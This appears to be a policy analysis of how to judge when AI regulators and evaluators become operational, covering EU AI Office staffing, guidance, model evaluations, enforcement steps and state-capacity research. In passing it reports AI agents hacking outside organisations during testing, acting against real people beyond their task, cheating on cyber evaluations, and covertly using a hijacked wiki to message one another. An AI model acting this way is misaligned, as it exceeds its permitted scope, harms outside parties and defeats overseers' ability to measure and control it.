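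A similar calculation for the AI Office gives very different results depending on the workload. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. At AMLA's ratio of five supervisors per firm, the office would need 135 people. If only ten companies made models dangerous enough to need that much attention, it would need 50. But AMLA's ratio is based on national authorities supplying more than half of each team, and the AI Office has no such partners in supervising model makers. If it had to supply all 11 members of each team, even ten companies would require 110 people, about as many as the two enforcement units will have if the Commission fills its 40 posts. Banks and AI models are too different for any of these figures to serve as a target, but one could use the same method to check a claim that 71 people are enough or that 200 are needed.

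### A two-stage declaration for an AI body

An AI regulator could adopt the American scheme by treating a case team as its basic unit. The AI Office's job notice already describes teams of technical, legal and operations staff who investigate companies together. The office would reach initial capability when one team could obtain the documents for one model, test it for one kind of danger, reach a finding that would survive in court and order a change. It would also need to repeat this when the company released a new model. An evaluator such as the British institute would not need to order changes or reach findings that would survive in court, but it would need access to a model.

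Full capability would require enough teams to cover every company whose models could do the most serious harm, and every kind of danger in the body's remit. For the AI Office, those dangers include chemical, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The teams should also be able to handle more than one emergency at a time. Days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked another company, Anthropic said that its own models had broken into three organisations during testing. If an office's only experienced team had been busy with the first case, it would have had no experienced staff available for the second.

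The word "maintain" would matter more for an AI body than for most military units, because a test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy for this year's, and the person who designed it may have left for a company. A declaration of capability should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, unless the body shows again that it can do the work.

With 71 people in its enforcement units, the AI Office probably had enough staff for initial capability in August 2026. It was probably short of full capability, since the Commission wanted about 40 more people for enforcement. Headcount cannot establish either level of capability, because a team can have the right people and never have tested a model together.

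The body is a poor choice to certify its own readiness. It may want to declare success early, or to look unready for longer if that brings more posts, as it did in 2013 for EU agencies with start-up status. AMLA will have a financial reason to begin on time. From 2028 the firms it supervises are to pay about 69 per cent of its budget, and the Commission warned that a late start would leave AMLA short of money. The parent government has a similar conflict of interest because it chose the deadline.

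An outside check can produce a different answer, as it did in the American military. In July 2015 the Pentagon's head of testing wrote in a memo that a key trial had not shown the Marine Corps' version of the F-35 fighter to be ready for real-world deployment. Nine days later, the Marine Corps declared initial capability. The European Court of Auditors could check the AI Office's staffing and procedures. The Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts has more of the knowledge needed to judge whether the office can test a model, but it also supports the office's supervision, so its members would partly be judging their own work. A few outside evaluators, perhaps from the British institute, could watch a trial run and report to the European Parliament.

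A drawback of certification is that, if the office is publicly found unready, companies learn when they are least likely to face scrutiny. The Parliament could publish only the result and keep the details of weak points confidential. The result should also have no effect on the office's legal powers. Otherwise, a company under investigation could ask a court to stop the case because the investigators were not yet certified.

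## First guidance and first evaluation

A regulator can influence companies before it can punish them, by telling them how it interprets the law. The AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", its term for large-scale harms from those models, but it doesn't specify which tests are good enough. Without guidance, a company may pay for the wrong tests or wait to see who gets fined. Early guidance lets companies correct mistakes while they are still easy to fix, and helps the regulator find out which companies plan to take a different approach.

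### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The main guidance for makers of general-purpose models is a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all makers of general-purpose models, and its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

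The Code is voluntary and creates no binding obligations, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, a law firm's summary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance by other means. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must find their own way to show that they meet them.

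Companies had about three weeks to decide whether to sign the code before the duties applied on 2 August. A day after publication, Meta and Google were undecided and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. On 1 August, Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The AI Office therefore knew, a year before it could impose fines, that it would have to check Meta's compliance and part of xAI's by some other standard.

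The Commission wrote the second document itself, guidelines on who the rules cover, and published it on 18 July 2025. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a maker's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Only the EU's courts can give a binding interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so it would struggle to fine a company for following them.

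"First guidance" could also mean an earlier date. On 4 February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the practices the Act bans, two days after the ban began to apply. An estimate that ends at first guidance should specify which duties the guidance explains.

### What a code by outside experts proves about the office

The Code was ready ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025. Andrews describes months of negotiations in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The delay was short given the number of participants and the three drafts it took. The AI Office organised this process, and most of the leading Western developers signed the resulting text, which is reasonable evidence that the Office can run a complicated consultation.

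The Code is much weaker evidence that the office can supervise anyone. Its technical knowledge came largely from the 13 experts, who did not have to stay once they had finished. Under the safety chapter, companies send the office a report on the risks of each new advanced model before they release it. Someone in the office then has to notice if a report leaves out an important danger or relies on a test that was too easy, which takes a skill that organising the drafting of a good standard doesn't require.

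Regulators often borrow expertise, and with good reason, since a small office writing alone would probably have produced a worse code. But the outside experts' work isn't evidence of the staff's ability. The guidelines are better evidence because officials were responsible for them, though they mostly show skill in interpreting law. First guidance is a sensible point at which to count the office as operational if its job is to steer companies that want to comply. The office also has to be able to test models if its job is to catch a dangerous one whose maker says it is safe.

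### Five events that could count as a first evaluation

A body's "first evaluation" could be any of five events, and the British and American institutes reached them at different times:

| Event | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A company agrees to give access | June 2023 | August 2024 |
| The institute tests a model | By February 2024 | By October 2024 |
| It tests a model before release | By February 2024 | By October 2024 |
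| It publishes a result | May 2024 | November 2024 |
| A developer changes something because of a result | By September 2025 | By September 2025 |

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised early or priority access to their models to the British taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute (AISI). The promise was political and did not specify any model or date. AISI reported on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. It published its first technical results on 20 May 2024. These covered the cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities of leading models, which it did not name, and how well their safeguards worked.

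The American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. It and the British institute tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and published the results on 19 November, four weeks later. Their report on OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, 13 days after that model came out. Both were "pre-deployment" evaluations because the testing came before release, but the public could not use the results to judge beforehand whether the release was wise.

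The American institute took less than three months to get from an access agreement to a published result, while the British one took about eleven. In April 2024 the two institutes had agreed to test models jointly and to share research and access, so the American one could learn from a partner that was already testing. Its speed therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was better organised. A government that builds an evaluator today could also learn from existing ones and would probably move faster than Britain did, so an estimate based on the British dates may be too long.

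The date of the last event in the table is the hardest to establish, because the evidence usually comes from the developer. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. At about the same time, Anthropic wrote that it had restructured one of its safeguards after government testers found a way around it. In Britain's case, this was 27 months after the first promise of access. The true gap may be shorter, since a developer could have acted on an earlier result without telling anyone. These changes were repairs to safeguards, and delaying a release would be a much bigger concession. A company could also easily give another reason for a delay.

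The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and it now seems to have a third name. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". The new name fits a September 2026 executive order that told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). A dataset that treated each name as a new institution would give one body three founding dates. The institute continued its work after the 2025 renaming, and in July 2026 it and the British institute jointly published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

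### Whether the British institute can still test the best models

A first evaluation in 2024 is weak evidence of competence in 2026, because the models have improved so much. More recent tests are better evidence. Britain's AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and in 2026 it had to replace its hardest cyber test.

That test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find a weakness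 the designers did not intend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that these two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes, at an estimated cost of $50. It also cautions that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

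These limits matter more for judging how dangerous the public version of the model is than for judging the institute. Within eight months, the institute had designed a much harder test, obtained the models with their safeguards off and found a clear difference between two generations, which few public bodies could have done. The setup error still counts against the institute. Because the two newest models succeeded every time, Zero Energy cannot measure how much better the next ones are, so the institute will have to build a harder test.

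Models can also undermine a test by cheating. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may score high without having the skill the test is meant to measure, so evaluators can't rely on the score alone and have to read records of what the model did.

An evaluator can temporarily lose the ability to run some tests. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action, outside their task, against real people and organisations. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it restricted internet access, set up live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure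 environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Almost three years after its founding, the institute could not safely do some of its most important work for about a month or more, and a timeline that ended at its first evaluation would not show this.

### What voluntary access leaves out

Because the British institute depends on goodwill, a company can refuse access, withdraw it or grant it too late to be useful. Companies can also choose among evaluators. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), reports that some companies said they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. This choice gives evaluators a good reason to be competent, but it may also make them reluctant to displease the companies they depend on.

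Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are an exception. In 2026 the institute tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found their cyber capabilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator needs nobody's permission to test such models. But unless the developer cooperates, it can start testing only once the model is public, and by then nobody can recall the copies.

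Even with full access, the institute cannot act on what it finds. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's three-part definition of accountability: someone can observe what a company does, a competent body can make the company justify it, and that body can impose consequences. A voluntary evaluator provides much of the first part, but it can only ask for a justification and cannot impose consequences. The institute doesn't seem to want those powers. In October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped to help develop good practice that could later inform formal standards.

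Defenders of this arrangement can reply that an evaluator doesn't need powers if it informs others who have them. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's findings have also reached company boards. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a commentator who urged business leaders to act on the institute's estimate that AI's offensive cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. A company may also share more with an evaluator that can't fine it. CFG makes a similar point about the AI Office, which has to win the trust of the companies it polices.

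This reply works well for dangers that other people can defend against. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, a warning gives companies time to fix them. The reply works less well when the only adequate response is to delay or withdraw the model, because no British body has clear power to order that. The institute could still help a foreign regulator such as the AI Office, if its agreements with developers allow it to share the information.

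### Whether the AI Office has run an evaluation

By contrast, the AI Office has had the legal power since August 2026 to evaluate a model without its maker's consent, and according to McNeil, the Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. But there is no public sign that the office has used its power to evaluate a model. A spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" about the summer's hacking incidents and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The office might have tested a model without announcing it, and nothing stops it from testing models that are already public.

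The Act partly determines the order of events. The office may evaluate a model to check its maker's compliance, but only if the information it has requested is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, the committee of member states. The lack of an evaluation four months after the powers began is therefore weak evidence that the office cannot run one. It would be stronger evidence if the replies to its information requests were inadequate and the office still did not evaluate a model.

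The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the office does not have to do the testing with its own staff. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety. The contracts were to cover dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, along with software for testing agents. Contractors can bring specialists whom the Commission could not hire on its own pay scales. They may also work for the companies whose models they test, so the office has to check for conflicts of interest.

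The Act's scientific panel cannot order a company to do anything, but its members can send the office a formal "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Such an alert can lead to an evaluation, and the Commission may pick evaluators from among the panel's members. The panel also advises on which models count as posing systemic risk and helps develop methods for testing them.

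CFG would have gone further and left risk assessment to a new institution, so that the office could concentrate on enforcing the law. This might produce better tests, but the office would still need technical staff to choose what to test and recognise flawed results. An evaluation by a contractor would count as the office's first, since the contractor would be acting on the office's behalf.

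## First enforcement

The first legal power a body uses against a company can range from a letter with compulsory questions to a fine of hundreds of millions of euros, and years can separate the two. By 6 December 2026, the AI Office had sent such letters, but there was no public sign that it had used any stronger power.

### From a question to a fine upheld in court

Enforcement has roughly six steps. For general-purpose models, the main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101* of the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds procedural rules, including how to open a formal case.

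| Step | Legal basis | What the office must be able to do | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | Ask the right questions and spot a misleading answer | First sent on 24 August |
| Formal investigation | Article 101 and the procedural rules | Identify a duty that the company may have broken, and assign people to the case | Reportedly planned for December or January |
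| Compelled access or testing | Article 92 | Test the model, or supervise experts who do | None made public |
| Binding order | Article 93 | Choose a measure that would work and show that it is necessary | None made public |
| Fine | Article 101 | Prove an intentional or negligent breach and answer the company's defence | None |
| Fine upheld in court | Article 101 | Defend the evidence and the reasoning before judges | None |

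These steps don't have to happen in order. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and ask for changes without opening a formal investigation, and it can fine a company just for refusing access. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make the offer binding and close the case without a fine.

Under the procedural rules, testers may get the same access as the company's own employees, including access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). The Commission can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. But it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline in its decision, so before the test begins it needs engineers who know what to ask for.

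Lawyers disagree about how strong the orders are. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. The first claim conflicts with Article 93, which lets the Commission ask a maker to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The second is closer to the truth, because the article's verb is "request" and the penalty for refusing is a fine. The procedural rules add urgent interim orders, which can keep a model off the market after only an initial finding of a breach. The four articles don't mention such orders, so a company might argue in court that only legislators could have created them.

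Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives a rough idea of how long the process takes, since the same Commission department enforces it. The Commission sent the social network X a first request for information in October 2023, opened proceedings that December and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the start of 2029. The EU's highest court can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine, and an appeal could add years. The Commission fined Google €2.4 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the fine was not finally upheld until more than seven years later.

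### The AI Office's first four months

The procedural rules came into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model makers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and that companies whose models pose systemic risks had extra questions to answer. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered copyright as well as safety and cybersecurity, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

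The office took 22 days to use its new power, which is fast, but it had spent the previous year in informal talks with many of the same companies. Sending questions to a whole industry does not involve accusing any company, and it is weak evidence that the office can build a case against one.

The requests that followed the summer's hacking incidents are better evidence. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a report of 14 October. To reach that judgement, somebody in the office had to read the documents and work out what was missing. The Commission also called a special meeting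 of its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two companies as under investigation in October, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. Two days later, Stanciuc reported no change. The Commission had wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

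The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, so four months without one is not slow by the standards of EU law. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a usual limit of ten. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had signed an open letter urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Six months from 2 August is 2 February 2027, so even a January opening would fall within that window.

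Politics may also affect the pace. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. If the Commission delays a case for diplomatic reasons, the date of first enforcement will partly depend on its willingness to act. That still matters for the lead-time argument, since an office that is able but unwilling to act will not stop a dangerous model. But a government could decide to act in a day, whereas training investigators takes much longer.

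### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

A case against OpenAI or Anthropic could also fail for reasons unrelated to the office's competence. Article 2(8) of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic's model also reached outside systems during testing. The exclusion is meant to protect innovation and scientific freedom, according to the Act's preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

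One argument for the Commission is that the same provision ends, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion", and the models hacked real companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out and starts operating in the world.

That argument has two weaknesses. The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an accidental escape from a simulated network does not fit that definition well. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) also points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model separately excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. That exclusion has no exception for real-world testing, so a company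 could lose the argument about Article 2(8) and still claim that its model had never legally been a general-purpose model.

The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model, such as the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, but not to work that comes before any deployment. On Apollo's reading, much depends on whether the company was already using the model for its own work or was only testing it, which the office can ask in a request for information.

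People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act partly supports this, since Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The argument is stronger for a model that the company later releases than for one that never leaves the company, because after a release the office could examine how the company handled the risks beforehand.

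The exemption probably covers ordinary testing before release, and the Commission's best case probably concerns a model that a company had already used internally or later sold. The Hugging Face break-in also happened before the power to fine model makers applied, and EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties. A fine for the break-in itself could therefore be challenged as retroactive, unlike a fine for a misleading answer in October.

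Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case does not give enough legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be broad. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If the courts read the exemption broadly, the EU will have a working regulator for released models but none for dangerous tests inside companies. The lead time for regulating those tests would then start with a new legislative proposal.

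### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, about 13 months after the National Assembly passed it. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, and makers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce the risks. The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the law, but it promised a grace period of at least a year before any fines. It also said it would investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations.

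Korea's grace period on fines runs until at least 22 January 2027. EU legislators wrote their delay into the law, but the Korean ministry chose its own and could extend it without a vote, so forecasting the first Korean fine mostly requires predicting ministry policy.

Even then, a fine might not mean much, because the maximum is 30 million won (about $20,000), which is trivial for a leading AI company. A company that neglects its safety duties for a very large model can be fined only after it disobeys a ministry order to correct the problem. That order would be a better endpoint than the fine, since the ministry would have to understand the model well enough to find a fault.

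California took the opposite approach with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties from the first day. Among other duties, the largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office already had lawyers, a budget and long experience of suing companies, so California had a working enforcer about three months after Newsom signed the law.

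That figure is misleading as a lead time for an AI regulator. SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to test a model or take it off the market. A lawyer who doesn't know how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon can still show that a company failed to publish a document. Giving the job to an existing office greatly shortens the wait for a first lawsuit but does little to help that office develop technical competence sooner.

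Outsiders can also have trouble telling whether anyone is enforcing the law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public record at that point didn't show whether it had dismissed the complaint, started preparing a lawsuit or never looked at it.

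### What a first fine proves

A fine is much harder to fake than a launch event, because the decision has to identify a company and a breach, and the company has strong reason to expose any mistakes. A body that wins a contested case about a dangerous model has shown that its staff can gather evidence, that its lawyers can defend that evidence, and that its government will accept the political consequences.

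The date of the first fine depends partly on luck. If two offices are equally capable but only one supervises a careless company, their first fines could be years apart, and the office supervising that company would appear to have become operational sooner.

An office can also choose an easy case. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applied from May 2018. Within four months, Austria's authority issued its first fine under the law, €4,800 against a business whose security camera filmed too much of the pavement. The case was sound, but it was little evidence that the authority could enforce the law against Google. The AI Office could similarly fine a small company for failing to publish a summary of its training data. Anyone who uses a first fine as an endpoint should check that the case involved the kind of danger in question.

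Deterrence is a bigger problem, because a regulator whose rules everyone obeys may never fine anyone. In the standard economic model, which goes back to Gary Becker in 1968, a company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of a penalty, *F* is its size and *G* is what the company would gain by breaking the rule. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the AI Act's maximum fine is 3 per cent of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue. If the company thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of paying the maximum, the expected cost is about one day's revenue. Skipping a test to release a model a few weeks early could easily be worth more than that. Fines alone will therefore probably not deter a company unless it expects the office to catch it, although the threat of a withdrawal or bad publicity adds to the cost.

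So the absence of fines could mean that the rules work or that nobody is checking. Other evidence can help to tell the two apart:

| Evidence | Points to deterrence | Points to inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on models chosen at random | Companies' safety reports prove accurate | Nobody runs such checks |
| Company behaviour as the powers approached | Companies added tests or delayed releases | Companies changed nothing |
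| Discovery of breaches | The office finds them, or companies report them promptly | Outsiders find them |
| Response to a known breach | A formal step, or published reasons for closing the case | No visible response |
| Informal talks | Companies made specific changes after objections | Meetings produced no changes |

The AI Office's record so far is mixed. In spring 2026 the Commission wanted access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, and a spokesperson said that the powers it would gain in August would secure access "if needed", according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that by 1 June Anthropic was set to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access. The Commission could not compel access for another two months. The prospect of those powers may have influenced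 Anthropic, but the company was already letting other important organisations test the model, so it might have agreed anyway.

Detection looks weaker. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. According to The Next Web, outside researchers discovered this before OpenAI or the AI Office did. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed late. It is also unclear whether the duty to report applied to those agents. Since August, the office has had one tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints, which could help it learn of such incidents sooner.

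Informal talks are the hardest part to judge. The European Commission calls its technical dialogues with companies a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether this approach is working or the office is too timid, because its best results and its failures will both leave few public traces. The office could help by publishing, without company names, how many objections it raised each year and how many led a company to run another test, add a safeguard or postpone a release.

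## What research on state capacity says to measure

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Researchers disagree about how to measure it, because a government can have sound laws and well-organised ministries and still fail at simple tasks. An AI office could pass several of its milestones and still fail in the same way.

### Procedures, capacity and autonomy

*What Is Governance?* (Fukuyama, 2013) compares four ways to measure how well a government makes and enforces rules and delivers services: by its procedures, capacity, outputs and autonomy.

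The emphasis on procedures comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described a modern bureaucracy as one with a clear hierarchy, defined responsibilities and officials chosen for their technical qualifications. Fukuyama would keep some of Weber's tests, such as whether officials are hired on merit, because these tests distinguish professional bodies from ones that give jobs to political allies. But a body can follow good procedures and get little done. Hiring on merit also doesn't ensure that officials update their skills as technology changes, which is a serious gap for a body that tests AI models.

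Fukuyama uses "capacity" to mean resources and the professional skill of the staff. Researchers often use tax revenue as a proxy, since collecting taxes takes skill and the money pays for everything else. But tax revenue also depends on how large a government people want, and it doesn't show whether officials spend the money well. Another measure is the staff's education and professional training. Fukuyama attributes part of the improvement in developing countries' central banks since the 1980s to better-trained staff.

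Autonomy is the freedom politicians leave to officials. Fukuyama thinks both too little and too much do harm. Officials with detailed or contradictory instructions can't adapt to new problems, while officials whom politicians don't control may start setting their own goals, as the German and Japanese armed forces did before the world wars. The best amount of autonomy depends on capacity, because skilled staff can use discretion well, while incompetent or corrupt staff need tighter rules. He therefore proposed judging each public body on capacity and autonomy together.

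### The dispute over results

Fukuyama gives three reasons not to judge a government's quality by outputs such as literacy, health and public safety, even though these are what people want from a government.

The most important, in his view, is that results depend on society as well as on government. In the 1960s the Coleman Report, a study of American schools, found that pupils' results depended much more on their families and friends than on what the public sector put into education. Two equally able regulators can also get different results if one faces a society better organised to resist it. In AI, the number of serious incidents depends on how capable the models are, how careful their makers are and how many people try to misuse them, so even an excellent office could see many serious incidents in a year.

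Services are also hard to measure. Test scores are a common measure of schooling, but using them encourages teachers to teach to the test. How quickly courts decide cases doesn't show whether their judgments are just. An AI office that had to report how many evaluations it ran could raise the number by choosing quick, easy ones.

Finally, people care how a government gets its results. A police state may reduce street crime through mass arrests and torture, but most supporters of liberal democracy would accept more crime to avoid those methods. An AI regulator could prevent many accidents by keeping every new model off the market, but few people would call that good regulation.

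In *Good Governance Means Performance and Results* (2014), the political scientist Robert Rotberg argued that if leaders aim to improve people's lives, researchers should measure the services people actually receive. He thought the alternative was to rate countries on impressions of how impartial or autonomous their officials are. In *Assessing Governance* (2014), Boardman also wanted researchers to evaluate policy outcomes, but only in areas where expertise in organisations and management would help.

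Holt and Manning (2014) sided with Fukuyama in *Fukuyama Is Right about Measuring State Quality*. They explain in the World Bank's *How can we measure state capacity?* that judging the quality of a service requires knowing how much it contributed to the final outcome, which is notoriously hard to establish. They would instead measure what central agencies such as finance ministries directly control, for example whether spending stays within agreed limits. They also want indicators to record behaviour, because governments can score well on indicators that record laws and organisation charts by copying fashionable forms. Many governments, for example, have adopted numerical limits on their budgets, with at best a marginal effect on what they do.

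An AI office isn't a central agency, so Holt and Manning's indicators don't apply to it directly, but it could still be judged on results it controls. Rotberg is right that a body's purpose is to produce results, and Fukuyama's first objection is much weaker when the result is close to the body's own work. Many people outside the office affect whether the public suffers a cyberattack, but whether the office's staff find a dangerous ability in a model they have tested depends mostly on them.

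*The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2016) describes an experiment that measured this kind of result. Chong and colleagues posted ten misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries. An international convention required every country's post office to return undeliverable letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days, while 25 countries returned none in that time. The written policy was the same everywhere, so it could not explain the differences. A similar test for an AI office would be to give its staff a safety report with a deliberate error, or a model with a known dangerous ability, and see whether they find the problem.

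### Form without function

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for taking on the outward form of a working institution without its function, the way some harmless snakes have the colours of poisonous ones. Pritchett and de Weijer (2010), in *Fragile States*, point out that it is much easier to create something that looks like a police force, with ranks, uniforms and weapons, than to create one that enforces the law.

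In the Solomon Islands, an international mission built a modern courthouse as part of a multimillion-dollar project. The courts used it twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique's government reformed its public finances so thoroughly that it compared well with nearly all other African countries on a standard assessment. But it averaged a B on the indicators for laws and formal systems and a C on those for putting them into practice. Officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed.

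Mimicry doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. In 1983, the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures behind it: outsiders can demand a certain form, professionals can come to regard it as best practice, or an organisation can copy others. All three could affect AI governance. A government might set up an AI safety institute because Britain has one, give it a director and a website, and sincerely believe it has made progress.

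Mimicry can also last, because if a body keeps its budget and reputation by looking right, its managers have little reason to risk a new method that might work better. When no one measures performance, they can't prove that the new method works better, and they will be blamed if it looks worse. Pritchett and colleagues call the result a capability trap, in which a state or organisation keeps "reforming" for years but hardly improves at its job.

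### Too much too soon

A new institution can also be given work it can't yet do. Pritchett and his co-authors call this "premature load bearing", comparing it to an athlete putting weight on an injury before it has healed. The work may damage what little ability the institution has. Staff who can't enforce a rule learn to ignore breaches, and the habit persists.

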